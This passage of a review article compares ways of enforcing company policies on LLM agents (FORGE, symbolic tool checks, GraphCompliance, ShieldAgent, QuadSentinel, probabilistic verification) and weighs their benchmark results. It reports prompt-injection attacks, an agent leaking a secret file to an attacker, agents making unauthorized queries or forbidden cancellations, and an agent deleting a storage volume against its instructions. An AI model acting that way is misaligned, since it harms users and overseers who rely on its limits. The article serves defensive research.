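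With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials, for instance when an agent tried to cancel an ineligible reservation or add luggage the customer hadn't requested. The agent still completed the task in about three-quarters of those trials.

Palumbo and colleagues looked for the source of the airline gain by splitting the task-model combinations by whether FORGE had blocked something. In the 33 combinations with a block, success rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. In the other 117, it was 84.8% either way. This is the pattern one would expect if the blocks caused the gain. In retail, the blocks raised success from 74.0% to 82.3%, but success fell slightly on tasks without a block.

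Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE, succeeding in 162 of 200 trials, compared with 165 without it. It gained two successes on tasks where FORGE blocked a call and lost five on tasks where FORGE blocked nothing. The drop is most likely due to chance, since results can vary this much with only four trials per task.

The abstract of the paper's first version reports that compliance on customer-service tasks rose from 48% to 93%. That test used six tasks, each chosen to provoke a particular kind of violation, with five trials per task and model. It also left the written policy out of the prompt when the rules were active. The full benchmark is therefore a better guide to what a company might gain.

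τ²-Bench mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, which an agent can reach while breaking rules, so neither success rate counts violations. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up product information before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those trials still earned full marks.

The second test used a system of five cooperating agents that answers questions about drug safety, such as whether a given drug raises the risk of kidney failure. One agent may query a US Food and Drug Administration database, but only after registering and receiving approval. Over 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE they made none, but the trials cost about a fifth more. The agents answered all 15 questions correctly in both conditions.

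This test is weaker than it looks from the numbers. It used only three different questions, and the unauthorized queries harmed nobody because the database contains public drug labels. Approval was also nearly a formality, since FORGE's message told a blocked agent to call the registration tool repeatedly until it received authorization. The test shows that FORGE can impose a sequence of steps on agents that would otherwise skip one, but not how those agents would cope with a supervisor who refuses.

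A smaller test repeated the email scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. When the only safeguard was a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent a secret file to the attacker every time. Under each of three rule configurations, it never sent the file and always completed the legitimate email task.

### What AgentDojo cost

AgentDojo is a benchmark for attacks in which a document, message or web page contains instructions meant for the agent. Palumbo and colleagues ran it with a GPT-4o model from August 2024 to compare several defences. Each configuration had 4,745 runs with an attack and 485 without. In all three rows below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after every batch of tool results. This simple measure alone cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%.

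| Rules enforced | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Restrictions on the whole context (FIDES policy) | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Restrictions on each argument (FORGE policy) | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The second row uses a policy from FIDES, an earlier system, that blocks every consequential action once an agent has read anything untrusted. An agent that has opened an outside email can therefore do little for the rest of the task. The FORGE policy in the third row checks where each argument came from. If the user typed the recipient's address, the agent may write to it even after reading an outside document. This difference nearly doubled the number of ordinary tasks completed, while the share of successful attacks stayed about the same.

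FORGE's true attack success rate is lower than 0.9%. On one task, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even when FORGE blocks them all. Excluding those cases, 10 of the 4,745 attacks succeeded. All ten got the agent to recommend a certain business in its final answer, which FORGE could not intercept because it is not a tool call.

But the agent also completed about 21 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than without the rules. FORGE refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent finished its task in only 36 of those. Agents usually recovered from a refusal on the airline tasks, but here they mostly didn't, probably because the blocked action was often the one the task required. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an attachment, the account number has to come from the attachment,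 and a rule that accepts only information from the user's own words and the company's records will reject it. A newer model might find more ways around a refusal, but it still couldn't complete a task that the rules forbid.

### Most requirements need only a simple check

FORGE's tests don't show how many rules need an event graph. Two other parts of the study by Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, whose violation rates appeared earlier, bear on this question. The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. In 61% of these, the agent received no safety rules and was expected to know what was acceptable. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven of the 80 had requirements precise enough to verify.

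They then went through the policies for three kinds of agent sentence by sentence. The airline policy came from τ²-Bench and the in-car assistant's from another benchmark. No suitable policy existed for an assistant that handles medical records, so they had language models generate one. They removed sentences that only gave information or that no agent could fulfil, which left 126 requirements. They judged that ordinary program logic could enforce 93 of these: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant.

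Simple measures cover 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. The most common is a check on the arguments of a single call, for example that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Others are a fixed confirmation dialogue or a standard text that the user sees after a cancellation. Only five requirements, all from the medical policy, depend on earlier actions or on the movement of data. Even these can be simple to enforce, for example by blocking all other tools until the user has logged in.

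The 33 remaining requirements fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral. Others forbid the agent from making things up. A third group sets the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The last group requires common sense. For example, the airline forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so someone has to decide what counts as asking.

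A company can sometimes make such a rule enforceable by rewriting it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is precise but would annoy anyone who phrases the request differently. FORGE's airline policy includes a version of the same rule that uses a helper program to determine from the conversation whether the customer has asked for compensation. The rule is then exact, but the helper may be wrong. The two teams therefore disagree more about what should count as enforcing a rule than about what rules can do.

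In the third part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks, with the full policy in the prompt each time:

| Agent and model | Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
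| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checks had no effect. For the airline, chance could easily explain both improvements, and the one with GPT-5 amounts to a single task. The other two improvements are probably real. Hong and colleagues think a refusal with a clear reason stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result and lets it try again.

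No run with the checks active broke an enforceable rule, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined and blocked violations. The in-car benchmark's own compliance score, which relies partly on a language model as judge, is somewhat more independent evidence. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

In a third setup, the medical assistant composed its own web requests to the records system instead of choosing among eight specific tools. It broke at least one rule in 39% of tasks, compared with 23% when it had the eight tools but no checks, so narrower tools alone prevented a good share of the violations. Task completion fell from 64% to 59% with the narrower tools, but rose to 67% once the checks were added.

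### Whether enforcement makes agents less useful

Hong and colleagues conclude that symbolic checks don't sacrifice usefulness, and Palumbo and colleagues describe FORGE as preserving task success with modest overhead. The AgentDojo result doesn't fit either description, because an agent that fails a fifth more of its ordinary tasks is much less useful. The added time and expense were small in most tests, and on the customer-service tasks the check itself typically took less than a millisecond.

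The kind of rule seems to explain the difference. In τ²-Bench, a task's correct outcome already assumes that the agent follows the company's policy. If the policy forbids a cancellation, an agent that cancels fails the task, so a rule that blocks the cancellation can hardly lower its score. The medical test had a similar safeguard. The original tasks didn't involve patient authorization, and Hong and colleagues added the information an agent would need to satisfy the new rules. AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, by contrast, were written without regard to where an address or account number came from, and some of them conflict with FORGE's rules.

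So the claim holds for correctly written rules that describe how to do the job properly, but not for rules that forbid a whole class of actions because some of them might be attacks. A company may still want the second kind. If its agent can send money, it may well accept losing 21 percentage points of completed tasks to cut successful attacks from 14% to under 1%. It should measure that loss on its own tasks, since the two policies in the AgentDojo test differed by almost 30 points.

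### How much of this needs a knowledge graph

None of these tests used a graph of regulations. FORGE's event graph holds facts about what happened in a session. These could be written as triples, but the graph has no ontology of regulated records and doesn't rank federal policy over state policy. FORGE's airline rules mostly compare a proposed call with the reservation and the conversation. Hong and colleagues wrapped ordinary tools in ordinary checks. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues likewise turn policy documents into guard code for each tool, which runs before the agent acts, and they also demonstrate it on airline tasks.

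Much of the benefit researchers have measured may therefore be possible without a knowledge graph. A company whose agent issues refunds or changes bookings would probably do best to start with narrow tools and a few dozen checks in plain code. If the company worries about planted instructions or split payments, it also needs a record of events.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of agents, though. An airline's refund policy fits on a few pages, but a bank's agent may have to obey several regulators that use different terms for the same thing. Hong and colleagues also note that benchmarks reflect what their developers find interesting, which may not be what companies worry about.

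The experiment also left out the requirements that stored knowledge would have helped with most. The researchers didn't implement ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because these called for expertise they lacked, such as which dosage units are appropriate for which medication. A hospital could store that knowledge as triples and let a single rule apply it to every drug. Similarly, a sum over payments to the supplier with two bank accounts goes wrong unless a stored fact connects both accounts to the same company, and a knowledge graph is a natural place to keep that fact.

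## Letting the language model decide, with the graph as its reference

A knowledge graph can also guide an agent without a rule engine. In that design, software finds the provisions relevant to a proposed action and passes them to a language model, which decides whether the action complies.

One reason to let the language model decide is that it can read both the regulation and the facts of a case, which usually come as prose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, gives different duties to a company that decides how personal data will be used and to one that only processes the data for that company, and an exception may be several articles away from its rule. Applying the GDPR therefore requires working out which role a company has and whether an exception fits the facts. A language model can also attempt the 33 of 126 requirements that, in Hong and colleagues'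 judgment, ordinary program logic cannot enforce. When the law changes, the company can give the model the new text instead of waiting for experts to rewrite the rules.

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can apply the purpose of a rule to a case the rule's author didn't foresee. A model that considered the purpose of the PocketOS instruction about git commands might also not have deleted the storage volume. But by the founder's account, the agent had that instruction in its prompt and deleted the volume anyway.

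The graph supplies the connections between provisions that models miss when they work from plain text. *GraphCompliance* (Chung, Onizuka and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this happens. A similarity search may find a rule but not the article it refers to. The model may take a series of questions out of order when each answer determines the next question. Or it may merge two checklists that never apply together, such as the GDPR's lists of what to tell people when a company collects data from them directly and when it gets the data elsewhere.

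### From a legal text to a judgment

Suppose the car rental company's agent proposes to send customers' booking records to an analytics firm outside the EU. GraphCompliance would handle this in four steps.

The first step, done once in advance, uses a language model to turn the GDPR into a policy graph. The model separates definitions from provisions that someone can comply with or violate, and breaks each of these provisions into a subject, a constraint, a context and a condition. Article 44, for example, lets companies transfer personal data out of the EU only if they meet the conditions in its chapter. Software then links each provision to those it refers to, using pattern matching to find explicit references such as "Article 5" and a small language model to resolve relative ones such as "paragraph 1".

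In the second step, a model turns the description of the case into a context graph, with triples such as (rental company, sends, booking records). The GDPR doesn't mention rental companies or booking records, only "controllers" and "personal data". A model therefore proposes legal labels for each item and gives each proposal a confidence between 0 and 1. The score of a label h is

score(h) = min{1, maxᵣ (s(r) + 0.3 · d(r))}

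Here r runs over the passages of the GDPR that suggested the label, s(r) is the model's confidence, and d(r) is 1 if the passage is a definition or similar explanatory text and 0 otherwise. A label with a confidence of 0.6 from a definition scores 0.9, so it ranks above a label with a confidence of 0.8 from an ordinary provision. Each item keeps its five highest-scoring labels.

The third step aligns the two graphs. For each important item, such as a company or a dataset, the software measures how similar the item and its labels are to the subject of each provision. It adds a small bonus if a label matches the subject's terms. A slower, more accurate model then reranks the candidates, and in the main tests the top eight were kept. Because the search relies on similarity, it can miss a provision that an exact chain of "is a kind of" links would have found.

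Finally, a language model receives these provisions and the part of the context graph around the item. It marks each provision as compliant, non-compliant, not applicable or impossible to decide on the evidence, and gives a reason. If it finds a violation, the software collects every provision reached by following cross-references from the violated one. The cross-references from Article 44 lead to Article 49, which allows a transfer if the customer explicitly consented after being told of the risks. In a second call, the model judges whether any of the collected provisions is a valid exception. If one is, the verdict changes to compliant. The software therefore uses the graph to find the possible exception, but the model decides whether a ticked box on the booking form counts as explicit consent.

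### More violations found, more false alarms

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 300 scenarios based on published enforcement decisions and official guidance. They withheld the dataset for reasons of research ethics, so outsiders can't check its labels. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the system reports). The model's prompt included the GDPR's text in the first column and the eight passages that an ordinary search ranked most relevant in the second.

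| Model | Full text | Plain retrieval | GraphCompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 49.8 | 50.6 | 57.1 |

All three models are old by now, but the gain was about as large for the strongest as for the weakest. Using a graph was not enough to improve results. GraphRAG, a well-known method that uses a graph only to find and summarise text, scored at most 47.5 with GPT-4.1, less than plain retrieval. Either replacing GraphCompliance's context graph with raw text or switching off its cross-references lowered its score by about ten points, which would put it below plain retrieval too.

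The F1 score hides a large shift in the kind of error. Chung and colleagues also report F2, which gives recall more weight. With P for precision and R for recall, the two scores are

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) and F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

so anyone can solve for P and R. With GPT-4.1, plain retrieval had an F2 of 43.4, which implies a precision of about 65% and a recall of about 40%. GraphCompliance had an F2 of 63.0, which implies a precision of about 46% and a recall of about 69%. It found many more of the real violations, but more than half of those it reported were wrong.

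That trade-off is reasonable if a compliance officer reviews every report, as Chung and colleagues intend. It would be a poor one for software that blocks an agent's actions, though naming the wrong article does no harm if the action violates another one. The false alarm rate also depends on the part of the law. On international transfers, where the conditions form a decision tree, large models with GraphCompliance raised a false alarm in 4.4% of the cases without a violation, compared with 52.2% for models without it. On the rights of the people whose data a company holds, the rates were 37.1% and 53.6%.

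When the judging prompt was also reworded without changing its meaning, GraphCompliance's F1 score varied between 53.4 and 59.9, a range slightly wider than its lead over plain retrieval with the same model. The lead seems real, since GraphCompliance scored higher with its worst wording than plain retrieval did with its best, but a rule engine's verdict doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

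In a revised version of the paper, a small classifier trained on labelled examples replaces the judging model. In one test, the classifier matched sentences from privacy policies to the disclosures that the GDPR requires, and it missed 44 true matches. In 43 of those cases, a relevant provision was among the ten candidates, at least by the team's approximate mapping, so the search had mostly worked and the errors came from the classifier. The classifier also needs labelled examples for every new regulation, which makes it slower to adapt than a model that reads the new text.

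### Questions about AI governance documents

All 300 scenarios that Chung and colleagues used concern a single law. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* combines the EU AI Act, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a list of security risks from the software security organisation OWASP. Five models answered 42 questions with and without a graph of these documents. Some questions asked for a definition, and others asked whether a piece of code complied with a given clause.

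An automatic score between 0 and 1, based mostly on matching words, rose by up to 0.13. For one model, Nemotron 30B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.79 with one version of the graph and to 0.76 with another. The fall may come from the scoring method, because a second language model graded the same answers and rated those given with either graph higher.

For the smallest model, Granite 4 Micro (three billion parameters), the graph raised scores on simple lookups by up to 0.21 but lowered them by up to 0.16 on questions that compared several policies. On harder questions, which required exploring the graph with search tools, Granite gathered an average of 0.5 pieces of evidence per question, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5 mini. The paper recommends giving small models the results of a simple search instead. This matters for agents because a check that runs before every action has to be quick and use little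 compute, so developers may be tempted to use a small model.

The experiment can't show how much the graph itself contributed, because the models received either both the graph and the original passages from the documents or neither. A plain text search might have helped as much. A graph whose labels a model made up did about as well as one built on a formal ontology of AI risks. Loose labels are good enough for a model that only reads them, but a rule engine needs exact ones.

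### An ontology in the prompt

Companies also use ontologies to tell an agent about its job. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) tested this with Foundation AgenticOS (FAOS), an agent platform that Tuan developed. The platform's ontology describes how people in a given role make decisions, who hands work to whom, and an industry's terms, metrics and regulations. In the experiment, software wrote the relevant parts into the prompt.

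Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B each carried out 50 tasks from five industries, three times in each of four conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. In the four conditions, the model received no added context, plain paragraphs from the documents behind the ontology, the structured ontology, or the structured ontology with a judge scoring the answer afterwards.

The ontology helped most with business metrics. On Claude, the score for giving values within the ontology's ranges rose from 0.37 to 0.74. Answers also fitted the assigned role better, and both improvements appeared on all three models. Results for regulatory compliance were weaker. The differences among the four conditions were significant on Claude and Qwen but not on Gemma (p = .051). Compared directly with adding no context, the ontology improved compliance significantly only on Qwen.

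Tuan and Sanyal attribute this to the models' training data. Major regulations are public and appear in it often, but a company's internal targets don't. Extra text may even hurt performance. On a task about PCI-DSS, the security standard for card payments, Claude scored 1.00 without the ontology and 0.42 with it. For Vietnamese banking and insurance, which training data covers thinly, Claude's average gain from the ontology was about twice as large as for the other three industries.

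"Regulatory compliance" here also means only the share of the regulations cited in an answer that apply to the industry. An answer could cite the right regulation, recommend breaching it, and still get full marks.

Other features of the experiment favoured the platform. The answer key came from the ontology given to the model, so models without it lost marks for not knowing figures they had never seen. Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer, including its own. Even so, the ontology's structure added little. Claude averaged 0.83 with the plain paragraphs, 0.77 with the ontology and 0.58 with no added context. The difference between the paragraphs and the ontology was not statistically significant on any of the four measures.

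### Where advice ends and a barrier begins

Tuan and Sanyal sort systems that combine a model with an ontology into six levels, L0 to L5. The right-hand column applies their scheme to an agent's actions.

| Level | Use of the ontology | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | No |
| L1 | Adds text to the prompt | No |
| L2 | Also filters the tools the agent may use | Yes, by removing a whole tool |
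| L3 | Also triggers approval steps | Yes, until someone approves |
| L4 | Also checks the model's output | Yes, if a failed check blocks the output |
| L5 | Also grows from the agents' experience | Same as L4 |

L1 is only advice. L2 is the first level that can block an action, provided the software refuses calls to tools it has filtered out. It can only block whole tools, so it can take away the refund tool but can't forbid only refunds above 500 dollars.

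FAOS operates at L2 and partly at L3. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that it constrains the model's input but doesn't check its output against the ontology, so an agent with perfect information can still give an answer that breaks the rules. L4 and L5 are proposals. The experiment also didn't test a barrier. Its fourth condition, which they class as L3, added a judge that flagged poor answers but left them unchanged.

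A language model's verdict can also be a barrier if separate software holds the action until the verdict arrives. The agent then can't ignore the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong.

### Agents that check themselves

In the design by Bandara and colleagues, the agent checks its own plans against the rules, rather than leaving this to a separate component. Before each call to the model, software adds the relevant rules to the prompt, with a reason for each. The rules come in four layers: rules for all agents, for one workflow, for one agent, and for temporary situations such as a supplier disruption. Before acting, the agent has to write down what it intends to do and compare it with the rules. It then goes ahead, changes its plan or refers the decision to a person. Operators can edit the rules without redeploying the agents.

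Bandara and colleagues argue for this by citing psychological research that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone else enforces them. They admit the comparison is limited, since a model reads the rules afresh each time and doesn't internalise them.

The paper tests the design on agents that manage a supermarket supply chain, with four scenarios and ten differently worded runs of each. The agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and the check took 0.65 seconds on average. In one of the two mistakes, the agent failed to refer a $45,000 order to a manager, although a rule required human approval above $10,000. The paper reports an escalation precision of 100%, which doesn't reflect this mistake because it covers only the referrals that agents made. The other mistake concerned a supplier who wasn't on the company's verified list. In both cases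 the agent had the right rules and noted the conflict in its written reasoning, but came to the wrong conclusion.

Ordinary software would have made neither mistake, because it only had to compare a number with 10,000 or look up a name in a list. The other two scenarios depend on similarly simple facts, so the test didn't include the cases where understanding a rule's purpose should matter most. Bandara and colleagues count the supplier scenario as such a case, but the rule to contact only suppliers on the verified list covers it exactly. They also claim that reasoning about rules is more robust than enforcing them from outside, but they didn't test a version with outside enforcement.

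### Better on average

Someone who wants the rule engine to decide can accept every improvement in these experiments and still object that none of them rules any action out. Suppose a model wrongly permits one forbidden action in 1,000, a far lower error rate than any of these tests found. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of n forbidden attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

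After 1,000 attempts, that chance is 63%. An attacker could need far fewer attempts, because they can try different wordings and keep the one that works. A rule engine with a correct ban on unapproved large payments blocks every such payment that reaches the enforcement point. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' decisions are probabilistic and open to prompt injection, and they recommend a deterministic layer behind the agent wherever a company needs certainty.

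The objection is strongest for payment limits and supplier lists, where software can check the facts on its own. It is weaker for the booking records. Before an engine can apply the exception in Article 49, someone has to decide whether the ticked box was explicit consent, and a legal term that vague is hard to write as a rule. If nobody decides, an engine with default deny blocks every transfer that relies on consent, including the lawful ones.

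## Rules applied to facts that a model has judged

Whether a ticked box amounts to explicit consent is a question about a single fact. In a third design, a model answers only questions of this kind and rules do the rest. The airline rule on compensation, which Hong and colleagues placed beyond the reach of ordinary program logic, would look like this:

offersCompensation(A) ∧ ¬askedForCompensation(A) → deny(A)

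The tool call itself shows whether the first condition is met. No database records the second, so a model has to read the conversation and answer yes or no. Software stores the answer as a "judged fact", and the engine applies the rule to it as it would to any other fact. A model can also judge whether a text is private or whether a message contains planted instructions, and rules can use those answers in the same way. In FORGE, a policy's author can call a classifier from inside a rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the FORGE paper, describes this as "an explicit design choice".

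A company can test a model more easily on a narrow question than on a whole verdict, because it can collect a few hundred conversations, label each one and count the model's mistakes. Limits, exceptions and priorities stay in the rules. But a misjudged fact can make the verdict wrong, and the risk grows with the number of facts the model has to judge.

### Five facts, each right 98% of the time

Suppose a verdict needs five judged facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

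0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so at least one is wrong in about 9.6% of cases. Errors about the same conversation are seldom independent, though, since one sarcastic message can mislead the model on several questions at once. Without independence, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, 5 × 0.02 = 10%. It reaches that maximum if no two errors ever fall on the same case, and drops to 2% if they all do.

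A wrong fact doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. A ban might have five conditions, each of which the model misjudges 2% of the time, independently of the others. If all five hold, any mistake lets the action through, which happens about 9.6% of the time. If only four hold, the engine wrongly blocks the action only when the model misjudges the fifth and gets the others right, which happens 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 1.8% of the time. A ban with many judged conditions therefore fails mostly by allowing too much, while a permission with five judged conditions, under default deny, fails mostly by blocking too much. For a payment or a deletion, it is safer to write the rule as a permission.

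### ShieldAgent: rules with weights

Chen, Kang and Li first released *SHIELDAGENT*, a guard of this type for agents that use websites, in March 2025. Before the guard runs, GPT-4o reads policy documents, such as the EU AI Act or GitLab's company handbook, and splits them into single policies, each with its definitions, scope and source. It then translates each policy into rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over a sequence of steps. The rules consist of true-or-false statements about the action and its circumstances.

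The first translation is often too vague to check, so GPT-4o revises it in rounds. It corrects rules that don't match the original text, splits compound rules, and replaces conditions that nobody could observe. To find vague rules efficiently, the software measures how closely each statement's wording resembles that of the others, assuming that concrete statements are distinctive. GPT-4o also merges duplicates. Review by human experts is optional.

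The software then groups the rules by action. Deleting data and buying a product have few rules in common, so when the agent proposes a purchase, the guard retrieves only the purchase rules. A language model plans how to check whether each statement in those rules is true. It can search the history of the run, send a yes-or-no question to a small model trained for the purpose, or call a content moderation service. Once every statement has a truth value, the guard generates code to check each rule.

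In AgenticRei or FORGE, a violated ban would now block the action unless the policy itself provided an exception. ShieldAgent instead gives each rule r a weight θᵣ and calculates

P(act) = (1/Z) exp(Σ θᵣ · hᵣ)

where hᵣ is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities of acting and not acting add up to 1. The guard allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least ε, a threshold that the user sets.

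Suppose the rules only restrict the action, so not acting satisfies them all, and the action breaks rules with a combined weight of w. The difference is then (1 − eʷ)/(1 + eʷ), or about −0.15 for w = 0.3 and −0.76 for w = 2. With ε at −0.2, ShieldAgent allows an action that breaks one rule of weight 0.3 but blocks one that breaks two of them (−0.29) or a single rule of weight 2. It can therefore allow an action that violates a rule even if every judged fact is correct. Chen and colleagues designed it this way because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all absolutely would raise many false alarms. ShieldAgent therefore learns the weights from actions labelled safe or unsafe.

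For their main test, they recorded about 3,100 runs based on 960 instructions in six web environments, including a shop, GitLab and a customer database. To produce unsafe runs, they attacked a web agent by planting examples in its memory or manipulating elements of web pages. Human annotators checked the labels. The table shows results averaged over the two kinds of attack. GuardAgent is an earlier system in which a language model writes code to check another agent's actions.

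| Guard | Accuracy | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy at once | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

The ShieldAgent paper's abstract reports an average gain of 11.3% over earlier methods, while its results section reports 10.2%. The first figure matches the relative gain over checking one rule at a time. ShieldAgent beat GuardAgent, the strongest rival on average, by eight percentage points. It also led on three existing benchmarks. But the unsafe runs broke policies that the team had already extracted, so the test couldn't show whether the extraction had missed a rule.

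The results with a live agent are less encouraging. When ShieldAgent checked each step and gave the agent feedback, the share of successfully completed tasks that also complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map site. ShieldAgent did better than the other guards in all six environments, but about half of the successful GitLab tasks still broke a policy.

### QuadSentinel: plain logic and a model as referee

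Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, a paper from December of that year, object to deciding by weighted probabilities. Their system, built at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, turns a written policy into true-or-false statements and ordinary logical rules. In their example, an agent tries to publish a secret access key in a public code repository. The policy "do not publish sensitive info" becomes

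¬(sensitiveInfo ∧ publishesContent)

GPT-4o does this translation in advance, and experts can correct it. While the agents work, the system checks both their actions and the messages between them, so it can stop planted instructions before one agent passes them to another.

Judging every statement at every step would take too long. A component called the state tracker selects the statements whose meaning is closest to the current message or action, plus all those that appear in rules about the tool in use. A language model judges the selected statements, and the rest keep their old values. A second component, the threat watcher, keeps a running risk score for each agent, which fades over time:

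new score = α · old score + (1 − α) · current risk

with α between 0 and 1. A high score makes the system judge more statements and affects how strictly it rules. The third component, the policy verifier, applies the rules and lists those violated, with the smallest set of facts that establishes each violation. For the access key, that set contains the two statements in the rule.

When the verifier finds a violation, a language model called the referee decides whether to block. GPT-4o-mini rules first, and if it would block, the larger GPT-4o reviews the case. A model can therefore overrule a correct logical result.

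One of the paper's experiments indicates that the second review also lets harmful tasks through. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 tasks that pairs malicious requests with harmless counterparts. The reported percentages fit 88 harmful and 88 harmless tasks, with QuadSentinel blocking 75 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. With a single referee and no second review, it blocked all 88 harmful tasks but also 30 harmless ones. The second review therefore seems to have released 28 harmless tasks and 13 harmful ones. Yang and colleagues call this a better balance, and it may be for a shopping assistant, but a bank would probably prefer the stricter version and have an employee handle the 30 false alarms.

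Having the model judge every statement, instead of only the most relevant tenth, didn't help either. The system caught no more harmful tasks, and the share of harmless tasks it blocked rose from 2.3% to 7.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse result to noise from irrelevant statements. This fits the arithmetic above, because extra correct facts can't cause a rule engine to make mistakes, but each extra fact the model judges is another chance of error.

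QuadSentinel, a newer guard than ShieldAgent, reached an accuracy of 93.6% on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of office tasks on websites. ShieldAgent scored 91.1%, GuardAgent 84.0%, and an agent with the policy in its prompt 77.9%. QuadSentinel also led on AgentHarm. But several of the ShieldAgent and GuardAgent scores match those in Chen and colleagues' paper to the decimal, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them into the QuadSentinel paper instead of running the systems again. They labelled their own subset of the ST-WebAgentBench tasks by hand, and on AgentHarm their guard watched a team of agents while the rivals' scores came from a single model. Because the conditions differed so much, the 2.5-point lead on ST-WebAgentBench is weak evidence that QuadSentinel is the better guard.

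The comparison of running times is more informative. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel added 33% to the agents' running time, ShieldAgent 62% and GuardAgent 124%. Both papers mainly used GPT-4o and smaller models. Current models would probably judge the facts more accurately, but neither paper measured how accurately its models judged individual facts, so it is hard to estimate how much the verdicts would improve.

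### Carrying the uncertainty through the rules

Both guards turn each judgment into a yes or no before applying the rules, which discards the model's uncertainty. Suppose a policy forbids sending a conversation to an outside service if any message reveals a client's secrets. A classifier gives one message a 45% chance of doing so and another 25%. If anything under 50% counts as "no", the engine allows the transfer. But the chance that at least one message reveals a secret is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't.

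This example comes from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (June 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities. Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest chance of a violation consistent with them. The engine blocks the action if that figure reaches a limit the company has set.

In the paper's main example, an agent removes sensitive passages from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. File A is sensitive with a probability of 0.9 and file B with 0.2, and the removal tool fails with a probability of 0.1. Three Datalog rules describe how sensitivity spreads:

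sensitive(A) ∧ removalFails → sensitive(cleanedA)

sensitive(cleanedA) → sensitive(merged)

sensitive(B) → sensitive(merged)

If all three initial facts are independent, the cleaned file is sensitive with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file with 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. Without that assumption, two general limits apply:

P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

P(X or Y) ≤ min(1, P(X) + P(Y))

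The cleaned file is then sensitive with a probability of at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, a limit reached if the tool fails only on files that really are sensitive. The merged file is sensitive with a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more, it would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the calculation that assumes independence.

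In longer runs, the same fact can contribute to the conclusion by several routes, so applying the two limits step by step no longer gives the exact answer. An exact calculation has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false facts, and 30 facts have over a billion combinations. The researchers track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 465 numbers for 30 facts. This is enough to express every rule, because any derivation can be rewritten so that each step has at most two inputs. Every real probability distribution satisfies the resulting constraints, but so do some sets of numbers that match no real distribution, so the calculated maximum may be too high but is never too low.

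The initial probabilities have to come from tests, and small tests leave a wide margin of error. Suppose a privacy classifier makes 2 mistakes in 100 trials. The statistical method the paper recommends puts its true error rate at up to 6.2%, at the 95% confidence level. For five such facts, the worst case is 31% instead of 10%. A company that wants to rely on the 10% figure needs a much larger test.

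### What the calculation achieved

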